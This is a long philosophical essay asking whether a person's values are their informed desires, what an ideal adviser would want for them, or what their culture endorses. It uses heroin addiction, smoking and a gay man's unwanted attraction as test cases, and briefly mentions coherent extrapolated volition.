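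In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith requires a person's desires to be coherent as well as informed, and expects fully rational people to agree about what anyone in a given situation should do. If Tom's rational self recommended heroin while everyone else's recommended treatment, at least one of them would be mistaken. In 1989, in the symposium where Lewis published his definition of valuing, Smith had argued that someone who judges a thing desirable but is too depressed to want it is to that extent irrational. So if Tom thinks treatment is worthwhile but despairs too much to want it, Smith wouldn't treat his lack of desire as evidence against treatment.

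As Sobel points out, Lewis requires the person to have accurate powers of imagination, but not every true belief. Tom would have to imagine what a year with heroin and a year without it would be like for him, and see which he wanted to want. He may barely remember an ordinary day without withdrawal, so imagining the year without heroin could affect him more than any statistic. But Lewis defines a value by what "we" would be disposed to value, so the result also depends on which people count as "we".

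### Why the informed self gives advice

A simpler definition is that people value whatever they would want if they were fully informed. The LessWrong article explains why this goes wrong with someone who wants to see a film. It makes sense for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and so would not want to look it up.

Tom's case has the same problem, with more at stake. If his informed self has no craving, that self doesn't take opioids and has no use for methadone or a weekly dose reduction. If Tom copied him and stopped overnight, Tom would be ill for days and would probably relapse. A relapse could then kill him, because his tolerance would have fallen while he was abstinent. But the informed self can take all this into account if we ask what he would want for Tom.

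Some invented numbers show how the two answers can differ. Suppose the informed self gives a year without opioids a rating of 10, a year on methadone 8, a year on heroin 2 and death 0. He would choose the first for himself, but for Tom he has to consider how each plan is likely to turn out:

| Plan for Tom | Chances after a year | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop abruptly | 10% opioid-free, 85% using heroin, 5% dead | 2.7 |
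| Start methadone | 60% on methadone, 39% using heroin, 1% dead | 5.6 |

He would recommend methadone even though he rates being opioid-free more highly. Smith makes the same point with Watson's example of a squash player who has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player might lose control if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

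The adviser still needs a way to decide what to want for Tom. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that an informed self may not share the actual person's goals. When a man wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his desire is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an informed self could want leisure for himself and, out of spite, hard work for the actual person.

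Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting someone to do well, and the theory was supposed to explain what doing well is. A definition of values would be circular in a similar way. We would trust the adviser because he wanted Tom to get what Tom values, but we would be using his advice to find out what Tom values.

Shemmer suggests a weaker requirement, that the adviser be able to justify his advice to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and who wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person has no good reason to do so. Similarly, if the gay man's informed self happened to adopt the neighbours' faith, the informed self's advice to be celibate might carry no weight. Shemmer thinks the best interpretation of Railton includes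 this requirement, but he argues that what such an adviser would recommend still doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

### Whether information settles what to do about craving

Full information about heroin presumably includes what it feels like. Vivid thoughts of heroin can set off Tom's craving, so Brandt's exercise might leave him wanting it more. The problem is worse for someone who has never used it. Suppose Tom's sister has no interest in heroin. If she came to know the high as vividly as Tom does, she might want it badly, and the simple definition would then imply that she had valued heroin all along.

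Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, the article with the film example, that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea. He doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer to judge his possible future experiences by his present values, without taking on the desires he would have in each future. This approach is sensible for him and for Tom's sister, but it helps Tom less because his present desires already include the craving.

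Railton's adviser could crave heroin and still want the sister never to try it, as Tom might. But an adviser who had just relived the high could overvalue future doses, as the patients on buprenorphine did when they were craving. Railton rules out such errors by stipulating that the adviser is perfectly rational. It is less clear whether a person could know what the craving feels like and still reason perfectly about it.

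Information may also leave a craving unchanged. If Holton and Berridge are right that craving doesn't depend on believing the drug is good, Tom could learn every fact about heroin and still want it. Brandt would then have to call his desire rational. Tom's wish to stop would also be rational if it survived, and the test doesn't determine which matters more. The gay man's attraction would probably survive too, but so might the shame he learned as a child. A desire's survival may only show that it is hard to get rid of.

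Railton thinks people's wants often move towards what is good for them without much reflection. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better by the next morning and buys it again on later trips, until he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad. Tom has learned to want heroin in much the same way, though it is bad for him. It ends his sickness within minutes, while the infections and lost jobs come later and could have other causes. Railton accepts that this sort of learning is unreliable, and that cultures can instil wants that conflict with people's interests. The gay man's wish to be rid of his attraction could be one such want.

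Asking what Tom would want if he were fully informed and had no craving does not resolve these difficulties. He would almost certainly not want heroin, but only because the question assumes he has no desire for it. The gay man's neighbours could dismiss his desires in the same way, by asking what he would want if he were fully informed and not attracted to men.

It sometimes seems fair to set a strong feeling aside. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a man trapped by a boulder who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could reflect dispassionately. Few people would object to setting aside his horror for a moment, since he wants to live with or without it. Tom's fear of withdrawal may be similar. His craving is harder to set aside, because the dispute is about whether it reflects something he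 values.

Which feelings we may set aside depends on why anyone should prefer informed desires. David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who think desires make things good have no reason to prefer informed ones. He compared improving our desires to changing the battery in a watch. Changing the battery makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on the watch, since if whatever the watch showed were the right time, there would be nothing to fix.

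Sobel replies that information corrects a person's picture of what they want. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. If she still wanted to marry him once she understood what it would be like, she would want the actual marriage.

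This is a good reason to correct Tom's beliefs about heroin and methadone, but not to remove his craving unless it misleads him. The craving may well mislead him by making the next dose seem better than it will be, or by keeping his mind off how he felt last Sunday. It would then be reasonable to ask him what he wants when he is comfortable, perhaps a few hours after a dose of methadone, and to treat any remaining desire for heroin as possibly his own. Lust may also mislead the gay man on a particular evening, but he might want a life with another man just as much if he understood exactly what it would be like.

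### Whether one person could compare every life

A fully informed Tom would have to know what each of the lives open to him would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable, because people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. His later paper gives the example of first kisses. Someone who had tried every possible first kiss would no longer know what any of them would be like for a person who had never kissed anybody.

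Tom's first month without heroin is similar. He would live through it without knowing whether it would get easier, but his informed self would know. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), writes that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Sobel considers whether amnesia could solve the problem. The informed self would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it. Suppose the informed Tom remembers both ten years on heroin and ten sober years as a carpenter. Carpentry may now seem dull to him compared with the high, though it never seemed dull when he was sober. Sobel adds that the informed self might go insane, or might get so used to perfection that he would think the actual Tom better off dead.

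It is also unclear which informed self should give the advice, since an informed Tom at 19, before he tried heroin, might disagree with an informed Tom at 30. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that an adviser who could appreciate every life would have a personality of her own. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others, so the choice is unlike one between licorice and peach ice cream. It takes a different sort of person to fully appreciate each life, and someone who could become either sort at will might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

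Rosati also objects that the actual person may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order a chocolate pie. Zhuang (2025) makes a similar point in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Suppose a man has no feeling for music but would become a fan if he were fully informed, so his informed self wants him to go to a nearby music festival. If he wouldn't enjoy it as he is now, it is hard to see why he should go.

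The best reply to the problem of comparing lives is probably to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which people must know everything about their options. A theory could instead require them to know only what they are capable of knowing. Tom doesn't have to compare every possible life to learn that methadone would let him sleep through the night, or that his old dose could kill him after a month without heroin.

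Gwern argues that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. If a few mistakes are acceptable, the adviser can judge from incomplete knowledge, as people do every day. One reader of the review adds that the theory needn't rank every pair of lives. If some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, perhaps neither is better for that person, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Gwern also cites the philosopher Anton Tupa, who argues that an adviser can know what a life is like without adopting the outlook of the person living it.

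In 2009, Sobel himself still regarded informed desire as the most plausible account of well-being. He answers the worry that an adviser's wishes would seem alien by pointing out that visitors ask local people where to eat and don't find it alienating to form new desires in response. This reply works well for Tom when the advice appeals to things he already cares about, such as his daughter or a night's sleep, but less well when it depends on a passion that the adviser has acquired and Tom doesn't share, such as one for chamber music.

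But requiring less information makes the result depend more on which facts a person gets and who chooses them. A nurse and a friend who uses heroin could each tell Tom only true things and leave him with different desires. The gay man's neighbours could likewise give him accurate accounts of every unhappy gay couple they had heard of.

### From one person to humanity

Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004 by proposing that a superintelligent AI should act on our coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as roughly what existing people would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. The LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author argues that this may inherit Sobel's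 difficulties, since working out what humanity would want might involve working out what individuals would want. But the proposal estimates what people value rather than defining value, so it can tolerate some errors. The article suggests simulating many versions of a person, which start from different times in their life and develop in different ways, and letting them vote and trade in a sort of parliament. This would avoid relying on a single version and make amnesia unnecessary, though the members might still think the actual person better off dead. One commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between people. For Tom, someone would also have to decide how many seats to give the versions of him who still use heroin, and requiring better self-control already favours those who don't.

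## The view that values are what a culture endorses

Tom learned that his old dose could kill him after a month without heroin because other people had died that way and somebody told him. People learn much of what they know about drugs from others, and perhaps they learn what is worth wanting in the same way. On the cultural view, a person's values are the ideals that people in their culture teach and approve of, and a desire that conflicts with those ideals is only a temptation, however strong it is.

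Hardly anyone defends cultural endorsement as a complete definition of values. Those who come closest are readers of Wentworth's essay who thought he was too eager to reject "goodness". AI researcher Abram Demski (*In Defense of Goodness*, 2025) accepts that goodness and a person's values are different things, but thinks people should keep taking part in the long argument about how to live that they inherit from earlier generations. He compares his position to that of the writer C. S. Lewis, who had a low opinion of people guided by appetite alone.

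### Harms that appear too late

Some harms appear too slowly for people to learn from experience in time to avoid them. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then let the pulp stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents an upset stomach, so a cook might conclude that boiling was enough. But small doses of cyanide can take years to cause visible damage, and by then she would have little reason to blame her cooking. She is safer copying her mother, even if neither of them knows what the extra steps are for.

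Cigarettes are similar. A 20-year-old smoker usually feels fine, and if he gets lung cancer, it will probably be decades later. The US Surgeon General's committee had to compare the death rates of large groups to establish the danger. According to the historian Allan Brandt, its 1964 report found that the death rate from lung cancer was 1,000% higher among men who smoked cigarettes.

This example also counts against the cultural view, since the knowledge came from medical research and not tradition. Americans had approved of smoking for decades while it was killing them. Tradition is probably a better guide to dangers that people have lived with for many generations. Mass-produced cigarettes were too new for that, and many synthetic drugs are even newer.

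Shared ideals can also correct a bias in felt desire. One commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* noticed that people yearn more for a new relationship than for the same relationship ten years later, when it has become much more valuable. The commenter wondered whether ideas of goodness are an attempt to make up for this difference. Such ideas could help someone who no longer feels drawn to old pleasures. A man in early recovery may feel nothing at the thought of lunch with his sister, but go because he believes brothers should, and find after some months that he looks forward to it.

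### Cooperation and bargaining

Shared ideals also make it easier for people to live together. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They searched the records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property, and found that people almost always considered these behaviours good.

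People in most of these societies would presumably condemn a father who injects heroin while his children wait outside their school. But the need for cooperation doesn't explain why anyone should condemn a man who injects it alone on his day off and turns up for work on Monday.

Wentworth (2025) agrees that rules about cooperation are useful. *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* compares goodness to religion. People can keep laws against theft and murder, and the habit of treating strangers fairly, without accepting that the ancient Israelites were right to kill everyone in Jericho. They can likewise keep the useful parts of goodness and reject the rest. One reader asked how anyone is supposed to identify the useful parts. This is difficult with drugs, because a rule such as "never drink alone" may seem merely prudish until someone has broken it for a few years.

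Demski gives a more ambitious defence. He suspects that a human brain contains several learning systems with somewhat different goals, so that even one person's values result from a kind of negotiation. He thinks goodness results from a similar negotiation among many people. Nobody can sensibly contradict a woman who says "I like quiet evenings", but her neighbours can object if she says "quiet evenings are good". People settle what they will pursue together by making and disputing such claims.

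If ideas of goodness came from fair bargaining, they would be good evidence of what people in the group care about. Wentworth replied to Demski that they mostly don't come from fair bargaining. He argued that ideas spread because they are good at spreading, sometimes even when they work against the values of everyone involved. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that the outcome of bargaining also depends on power. Someone who doubled his bargaining power through a clever investment could change what is good, which seems absurd if goodness is supposed to be objective.

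The history of smoking supports both complaints. Tobacco companies had the money to advertise cigarettes for decades, and their success helped make people in the culture endorse smoking, but few people would say that it made smoking good.

### Norms a person has made their own

Demski also points to an objection Byrnes made in the comments on Wentworth's essay. Byrnes divides what Wentworth calls values and goodness into three groups: norms a person has internalised, norms the person hasn't internalised, and desires the person has independently of norms or even against them. His examples are about the 12-year-old girl who loves a certain style of dress. The smoking examples are additions.

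| | The girl | A smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Internalised norm | Loves wearing a crop-top with giant sweatpants, which she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities | Would be ashamed to smoke near his grandchildren, even if nobody found out |
| Norm not internalised | Rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue | Shrugs when his doctor tells him he ought to quit |
| Desire independent of norms | Arranges her pillows in a cosy way that she has never mentioned to anyone | Craves a cigarette when he wakes up |

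Byrnes thinks Wentworth treats the second and third groups as if they were the only ones. The girl would be insulted to hear that she likes her clothes only because she is copying other people. She did copy them, but her enthusiasm is as real as her fondness for her pillows. Wentworth accepted this point.

Once he accepts it, though, "culture" and "felt desire" are no longer opposites, because where a value came from is a separate question from how a person experiences it. Another commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* compared Wentworth's division to sorting computers into laptops and machines that run Unix, when many computers are both. The same commenter thought that anyone who follows their longings believing them free of culture is deeply confused.

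Culture may shape even the feelings that seem most natural. A third commenter argued that people would have much less empathy without generations of teaching, and pointed out that people in most times and places considered wars of conquest glorious. A fourth argued that if praise, blame and imitation train people's longings, then someone who rejects goodness altogether also changes what he will long for later. For example, a young man who stops listening to anyone who disapproves of heroin, and spends his evenings with people who admire it, may come to admire it too.

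These are good reasons to think that culture causes many of a person's values, but they don't show that a person's values are whatever people in the culture endorse. The girl's parents and most other people around her endorse kindness, but if she only rolls her eyes at it, she doesn't yet value it. A defender of the cultural view would do better to count only the norms that a person has internalised. The view would then compete less directly with the others, because it would need an account of what internalising a norm involves, and the obvious candidates are felt desire, second-order desire and judgement.

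### How Americans came to disapprove of smoking

Drugs are a useful test of the cultural view because approval of them can change within a lifetime. According to Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, Americans thought smoking was stylish and sophisticated through the 1950s, and film stars and doctors endorsed it. By the 1990s, many Americans thought it was disgusting, inconsiderate and wrong.

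Allan Brandt describes the day in 1964 when the Surgeon General released his committee's report on smoking. Signs in the auditorium prohibited smoking, while reporters smoked in the corridors outside. The United States then had 70 million regular smokers. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12% in 2022.

The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this kind of change moralisation, the process that turns a preference into a value. By a value he means something that people treat as a matter of right and wrong, a narrower definition than most of those above. Someone who avoids cigarettes because they make him cough has a preference, but if he thinks smoking is wrong, he has a value. He is then more likely to pass it on to his children, look for further reasons to support it and feel disgusted by smokers.

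Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, explain that evidence about second-hand smoke was so important because many Americans think people may harm themselves but not others. The belief that smoke harms bystanders therefore gave them grounds for calling smoking immoral. In Hindu India, where morality covers a broader range of behaviour, including questions of purity, people can moralise things without finding a victim first. Psychology in Action reports more recent studies in which perceived harm was a powerful cause of moralisation.

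A defender of the cultural view would welcome this, because people learned that smoking was harmful and changed their ideals to match. But Rozin also thinks people moralise an activity more readily when they associate it with a group they already look down on. Public disapproval of a drug may therefore reflect knowledge about the drug, contempt for its users, or both, and a person who absorbs the disapproval usually can't tell how much comes from each.

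Officials also moralised smoking on purpose. The Norwegian study *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* describes "denormalisation", a policy that governments adopted in the late 1990s to counter tobacco advertising. It included bans on smoking indoors, smoking in cars with children, and displaying cigarettes in shops. The policy seems to have reduced smoking, but it also stigmatised the people who kept smoking, including some who had tried to quit and failed. According to *A Person-Centered Approach to Moralization*, similar efforts in the US made it acceptable for people and institutions to disparage smokers.

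### Whether smokers' values changed

Suppose a man called Walter started smoking in 1955, at 17, because the actors he admired smoked. He smoked a pack a day for the next 40 years and enjoyed it about equally throughout. If a person's values are whatever people in his culture endorse, smoking was one of Walter's values in 1955 but no longer was by 1995, because public opinion had turned against smoking. It is hard to believe that his values would have changed in this way even if he never noticed the change in opinion.

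He almost certainly did notice, and he could have responded in several ways. He might think people make too much fuss and smoke on the porch only to keep the peace, in which case he knows the new norm but hasn't internalised it. He might always have wanted to see his grandchildren grow up, and have learned in 1964 that cigarettes made this less likely, which changed his beliefs but not his basic values. Or he might have come to feel that smoking is dirty and wrong, and be ashamed of it even when he is alone. Only in the last case have other people's attitudes clearly changed what he values.

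Asking Walter about a harmless cigarette could test whether he objects to the danger or to smoking itself. If he objects only to the danger, his objection should disappear. Attitudes to vaping suggest that some people would still object. *A Person-Centered Approach to Moralization* found that moral convictions about smoking carried over to vaping, although most health authorities consider vaping much less harmful. People who condemned vaping also seemed to condemn a lack of self-control. If so, they may partly object to dependence itself.

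Surveys don't show that smokers simply adopted the new norm. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* covered daily smokers in Canada, the US, the UK and Australia. The researchers expected them to report increasing disapproval. Instead, smokers generally became less likely to say that society disapproved of smoking, or that people important to them thought they shouldn't smoke, despite a rise around 2006. Their own negative opinions of smoking also generally declined, but did not change in the US or Australia.

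This doesn't show that individual smokers grew fonder of smoking, because the survey covered only people who still smoked every day, and those who had come to dislike it most may have quit. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, the proportion who said that more than half of their five closest friends smoked did not change, which may help to explain why those who kept smoking didn't feel more pressure. A smoker whose friends nearly all smoke can go for weeks without meeting much disapproval.

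It also seems to matter whether smokers make the norm their own. *Smoker Identity and Its Potential Role in Young Adults’ Smoking Behavior*, a review of interview studies, found that a conflict between smoking and something else people cared about, such as being a good mother, could lead them to try to quit. But people who had stopped because of those around them, rather than because of their own wants and needs, might still smoke again. If Walter quits only because his office has banned smoking, he may well start again when he retires.

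### Cultures that encourage drug use

Walter grew up in an America that encouraged him to take up an addictive drug. At 17 he hated the taste of cigarettes but kept smoking to look grown up. If a culture's ideals determined its members' values, smoking would have been one of his, and a doctor who warned him against it in 1955 would have been urging him to act against his values. The doctor was ahead of his time, but that is hard to say if the only standard is what people approved of then.

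Demski partly answers this by treating the negotiation over what is good as a process of discovery. On this interpretation, Americans in 1955 hadn't yet discovered that smoking was bad, but the doctor had. But then something other than their approval must make smoking bad, and the view becomes a theory about how people learn what is valuable.

In many places people still encourage men to smoke and condemn women who do. *Stigma toward female smokers* reports that people often treat men's smoking as normal, or associate it with independence, masculinity and relief from stress, but see women's smoking as unfeminine. It cites a study by Thoma and Weber in which viewers found male models more masculine and attractive when they smoked, but found female models less attractive. Suppose a brother and sister in such a place each smoke ten cigarettes a day, crave them equally and both want to quit.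 If values were what a culture endorses, smoking would be one of his values but not one of hers, which would be a very odd conclusion.

Drug use also has norms, which can push people to use more than they would alone. When five friends in a British pub buy drinks in rounds, each is expected to pay for all five once. Anyone who leaves after two drinks either pays for drinks he won't have or looks mean, so a man who wanted two drinks may have five. People who inject heroin together may expect one another to share with someone in withdrawal, or to warn of a dangerously strong batch. The same group may hold both kind and harmful norms. A man can buy his round because he values being generous to his friends, without valuing the fifth drink.

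### Identifying as an addict

These norms become more powerful when drug use is part of a person's identity. Pickard (2026) draws on work by the social psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner to explain how. People expect members of a social group to believe, want and do certain things. They expect doctors to care for their patients, for instance, and sports enthusiasts to spend a lot of time following sports. These expectations are also standards, so members adjust their behaviour, and even their feelings, to meet them. Members try hardest when belonging matters to them, because they fear the group will reject them.

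Addicts are supposed to use drugs, and to use them self-destructively. Someone who gets friends, a daily routine and a sense of who they are from being an addict therefore has a reason besides craving to keep using. Pickard thinks this helps explain why some people don't quit, especially if they can't picture life after recovery.

This is the cultural view's best example, since it shows how a group could teach someone to value a drug that nearly everyone else condemns. But the addict may value the belonging and not the drug. One way to tell is to imagine that all his friends quit together and kept meeting. If he would happily quit with them, he probably valued their company. If he would feel that they had betrayed something, drug use itself may be among his values.

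Pickard supports her explanation with evidence about people who quit smoking. The psychologist Robert West asked a group of long-term smokers who had stopped that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those people were still not smoking, while everyone who had said smoker was smoking again.

The difference is striking, but West's study was informal, and he didn't assign the labels at random. Suppose half of the smokers were only mildly dependent and had an even chance of quitting, while the other half were severely dependent and had no chance. If the mildly dependent smokers tended to feel they had already succeeded, and so called themselves ex-smokers, the results would look like West's even if the label had no effect. His group may also have been unusual. *English Stop-Smoking Services* followed 3,057 people who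 used the national services, and breath tests confirmed that only 7.7% were abstinent after a year. That is a longer period and a stricter test than West's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

According to Pickard, later and larger studies by West and his colleagues also link a non-addict identity with staying abstinent, greater confidence and less use of unhealthy substitutes. These studies have limits too. In *Does non-smoker identity following quitting predict long-term abstinence?*, Tombor, Shahab and colleagues (2015) began with a representative sample of 574 people in England who had quit in the past year. About 80% already thought of themselves as non-smokers. The researchers could follow up only 179 people after three months and 163 after six, and they relied on self-reported smoking. Many participants had also been abstinent for some time when the study began. Someone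 who has gone eight months without a cigarette may think of herself as a non-smoker because she has succeeded, which makes it harder to tell how much the identity helped.

Thinking of oneself as a non-smoker doesn't always help either. *Development and Validation of Positive Smoker Identity Questionnaire (PSmoQi)* reviews studies of people who smoke but deny being smokers. These people tended to smoke only occasionally and tended not to have tried to quit in the past year. One young adult in *Smoker Identity and Its Potential Role in Young Adults' Smoking Behavior* found it hard to think about when to quit because they didn't really feel like a smoker.

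Calling oneself an addict doesn't always lead to using, either. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous who haven't had a drink for 30 years still introduce themselves as alcoholics. Pickard's explanation can accommodate this, because the group expects people who call themselves alcoholics not to drink, and that expectation matters more than the label itself.

### When a person belongs to several cultures

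Most people belong to several groups that want different things from them. Walter's church may have condemned cigarettes in 1955 while his friends handed them round. A woman with a heroin addiction may have a family that wants her to stop, friends who would feel judged if she did, and a recovery group that expects her to call every evening. If her values are what her culture endorses, it isn't clear which group's endorsement counts.

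If a culture's values were those of its largest group, people's values would depend on which country they lived in. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* describes Denmark as lenient about smoking compared with the US, but a smoker doesn't change his values just by moving from Copenhagen to Boston. It would also mean that members of a minority could never value anything that most other people disapproved of, including their own religion.

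Demski suggests that groups in conflict should try to bargain and form a larger group, which could then argue about what is good for all of them. This advice is less helpful to the woman than it may be to two neighbouring tribes, because her family and her friends who use are unlikely to sit down together, and she has to decide tonight whose call to answer. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong commenter, replied that groups don't have to merge their values, because they can agree on boundaries and pursue different things within them. He therefore regards goodness as a matter of boundaries and coordination, not as anyone's values.

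A more natural answer is that the group she identifies with counts most. That explains why her recovery group's approval might matter more to her than a stranger's. But people often have some choice about which group to identify with, and they choose partly by what they already care about. If she joins the recovery group because she wants to be sober, she valued sobriety before the group could endorse it.

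## What separates an addictive desire from a merely stigmatised one

A woman who wanted to be sober before she joined a recovery group probably wants that whatever the group thinks. A gay man's wish to stop being attracted to men seems instead to come from his neighbours. Many people see this difference at once but struggle to explain it.

Alicorn's *wanting to want*, an earlier LessWrong post, describes a similar pair. Mimi is addicted to heroin and wants not to want it. Larry grew up believing that homosexuality is gross and wrong, so he is repelled by his desire for his neighbour Ted and desperately wants to be rid of it. Alicorn wouldn't say that Mimi wants heroin at heart, but is tempted to say that Larry is a gay man whose upbringing gave him an alien wish to lose his desire. One reader couldn't see what distinguishes Mimi's wish from Larry's, and found this troubling.

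### Whether the wish to be rid of the desire depends on stigma

Another reader answered that Larry probably has no basic desire to stop being gay. He wants to do the right thing and mistakenly believes that homosexuality is wrong, so losing that belief would end his conflict. Mimi, by contrast, objects to heroin because it keeps her from other things she wants.

One test is to ask whether the person would still want to be rid of the desire if nobody disapproved of it and he felt no shame about it. A heroin user probably would, because he would still wake up ill and find that his old pleasures no longer attracted him. A gay man who had wanted to change would probably stop wanting to, though it might take him years.

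The test has to remove the shame a man has learned as well as other people's disapproval, because a man who moves to a tolerant city at 40 may still feel the shame he was brought up with. But removing everything he learned from people who condemn homosexuality may also remove beliefs that he now holds for himself. The evangelical Christ on Campus Initiative quotes a man who is attracted to men but refuses to call himself gay because he finds his identity in Christ. He might still disown the attraction even if everyone he knew approved of gay relationships. The test would then put his attraction in the same category as the heroin user's craving.

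Alicorn's reader would probably reply that such a man's religious beliefs are false. But then we would have to settle whether a religion is true before we could find out what one man values, which seems too much to require. It is better to accept the result. This man's wish may not depend on what other people think, and if so, he differs from the gay man whose wish does. Similarly, a heroin user whose only complaint is that his family despises him might stop wanting to quit if they stopped despising him. The test therefore applies to individuals rather than to heroin and homosexuality in general.

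People also want to lose desires that they can't satisfy. One reader pointed out that Larry might live where there are hardly any other gay men and be unable to move. He could then sensibly want to be attracted to women, even if the whole town approved of him, and it would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't value love between men. We can address this by asking whether he would still want to change if Ted loved him back. But to be fair, we should then ask whether the heroin user would still want to stop if he had a free and endless supply. Some users would say yes, because of what they have lost because of heroin, and others would say no.

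### Whether "wanting" has outrun liking

If incentive sensitization explains the heroin user's craving, he "wants" heroin far more than he enjoys it. The gay man presumably enjoys being with men about as much as he wants to be with them. This difference would be a convenient way to tell the two desires apart, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone, including the person who has the desire, approves of it.

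Shame can also produce a gap between wanting and liking. A man who has absorbed his neighbours' disgust may long for sex with men all week, feel only dread while having it, and long for it again the next day. And many people with alcohol use disorder still like alcohol as much as ever, so they may have no such gap.

The best reply is to ask what is suppressing the pleasure. If the gay man began to enjoy sex once he felt safe, shame was suppressing his pleasure. A heroin user who has become tolerant might not enjoy heroin any more than he does now, even if he felt perfectly safe. This is fair, but it brings back the question of what each man would be like without stigma. And even a proven gap between wanting and liking would show only that the user's desire is stronger than the pleasure warrants, and he might still value the pleasure that remains.

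### Whether the desire crowds out other concerns

The commenter's heroin user has stopped longing for anything except heroin. This seems a more serious change than shame, and the gay man need not have gone through it. If he found a partner, he would probably want to cook for him and meet his friends, and would worry about his health, so his attraction would give him more to care about.

A new mother's devotion to her baby can crowd out other concerns too. The gay man's life may also have become very narrow, because he avoids old friends who ask about girlfriends and has left the choir where he met a man he liked.

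In his case, hiding the desire is what crowds out other things. One could check this by seeing whether he went back to the choir once he had nothing to hide. The mother would still leave the baby with a neighbour if her own father were dying. The father who injects heroin while his children wait outside their school doesn't make such exceptions, even for people he says matter more to him. His desire seems to differ from the others because it doesn't give way when something he considers more important comes up. This is a matter of degree, and it fits severe addiction much better than mild addiction.

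### How the desire arose

A heroin user wouldn't crave heroin if he had never taken it, whereas a gay man's attraction developed without any drug. This difference may seem to show that the craving isn't really the user's own.

A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* gives an example that makes this more plausible. After bad experiences in childhood, Alex came to assume that doing a certain thing would keep him safe, and he has longed to do it ever since. As an adult, he realises that the assumption is badly out of date, but he can't get rid of it, and the longing persists. The commenter asks whether the thing Alex longs for is one of his values. The natural answer is no, since the longing rests on a mistake that Alex himself has recognised.

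But many desires have unpromising origins without being mistakes. A man may have taken up the piano to impress a girl and now love it for itself. A fetish might begin with a chance event in childhood. The gay man's neighbours would also use the origin of his desire to dismiss it, since some Christians attribute same-sex attraction to the fall of man.

Alex's longing is discredited because it still depends on the old assumption, whereas the pianist's love of music no longer depends on the girl. A heroin user's craving may resemble Alex's longing if it makes each dose seem better than it will be. But if he expects exactly the relief he gets, the craving's origin in a drug does little to discredit it.

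### Whether the desire does harm apart from punishment

Heroin can kill people even if nobody disapproves of their using it. Alicorn's reader imagined a "Heroin 2.0" without most of heroin's bad effects, including the loss of motivation, and thought Mimi would be much less bothered by wanting it. The gay man's problem is his neighbours' disapproval, so he would need neighbours who accepted him rather than a different version of love between men.

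Gay people have higher rates of depression, anxiety, addiction and suicidal behaviour, and those who condemn homosexuality could point to this as harm. According to the Christ on Campus Initiative, which does not advocate gay relationships, researchers have mainly explained the difference by the stress of belonging to a stigmatised minority. Some of heroin's harms, such as imprisonment and overdoses caused by illegal supplies of unknown strength, also come from other people. Keith Richards avoided many of these harms with pure heroin and good doctors. But dependence and withdrawal would remain even if every pharmacy sold heroin.

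People can value what harms them, but the harm becomes relevant when it falls on things they care about more. A mountaineer who has lost toes may climb again, knowing the harm it can do. Mimi complains about the harm heroin does to her, and if she means it, that harm helps to explain why she would refuse to accept it for the sake of the drug.

However, if Mimi would be content to want Heroin 2.0, a harmless version of the drug, she doesn't object to the desire for heroin as such, and she may value the high. Her case is then closer to Larry's than it first seemed, because both of them would keep the desire if it stopped doing them so much harm. They differ in where the harm comes from. That difference is an excellent reason to treat Mimi's addiction and leave Larry alone, but it is a weaker reason to say that only one of them values what they desire.

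### The willing addict and the celebrated drinker

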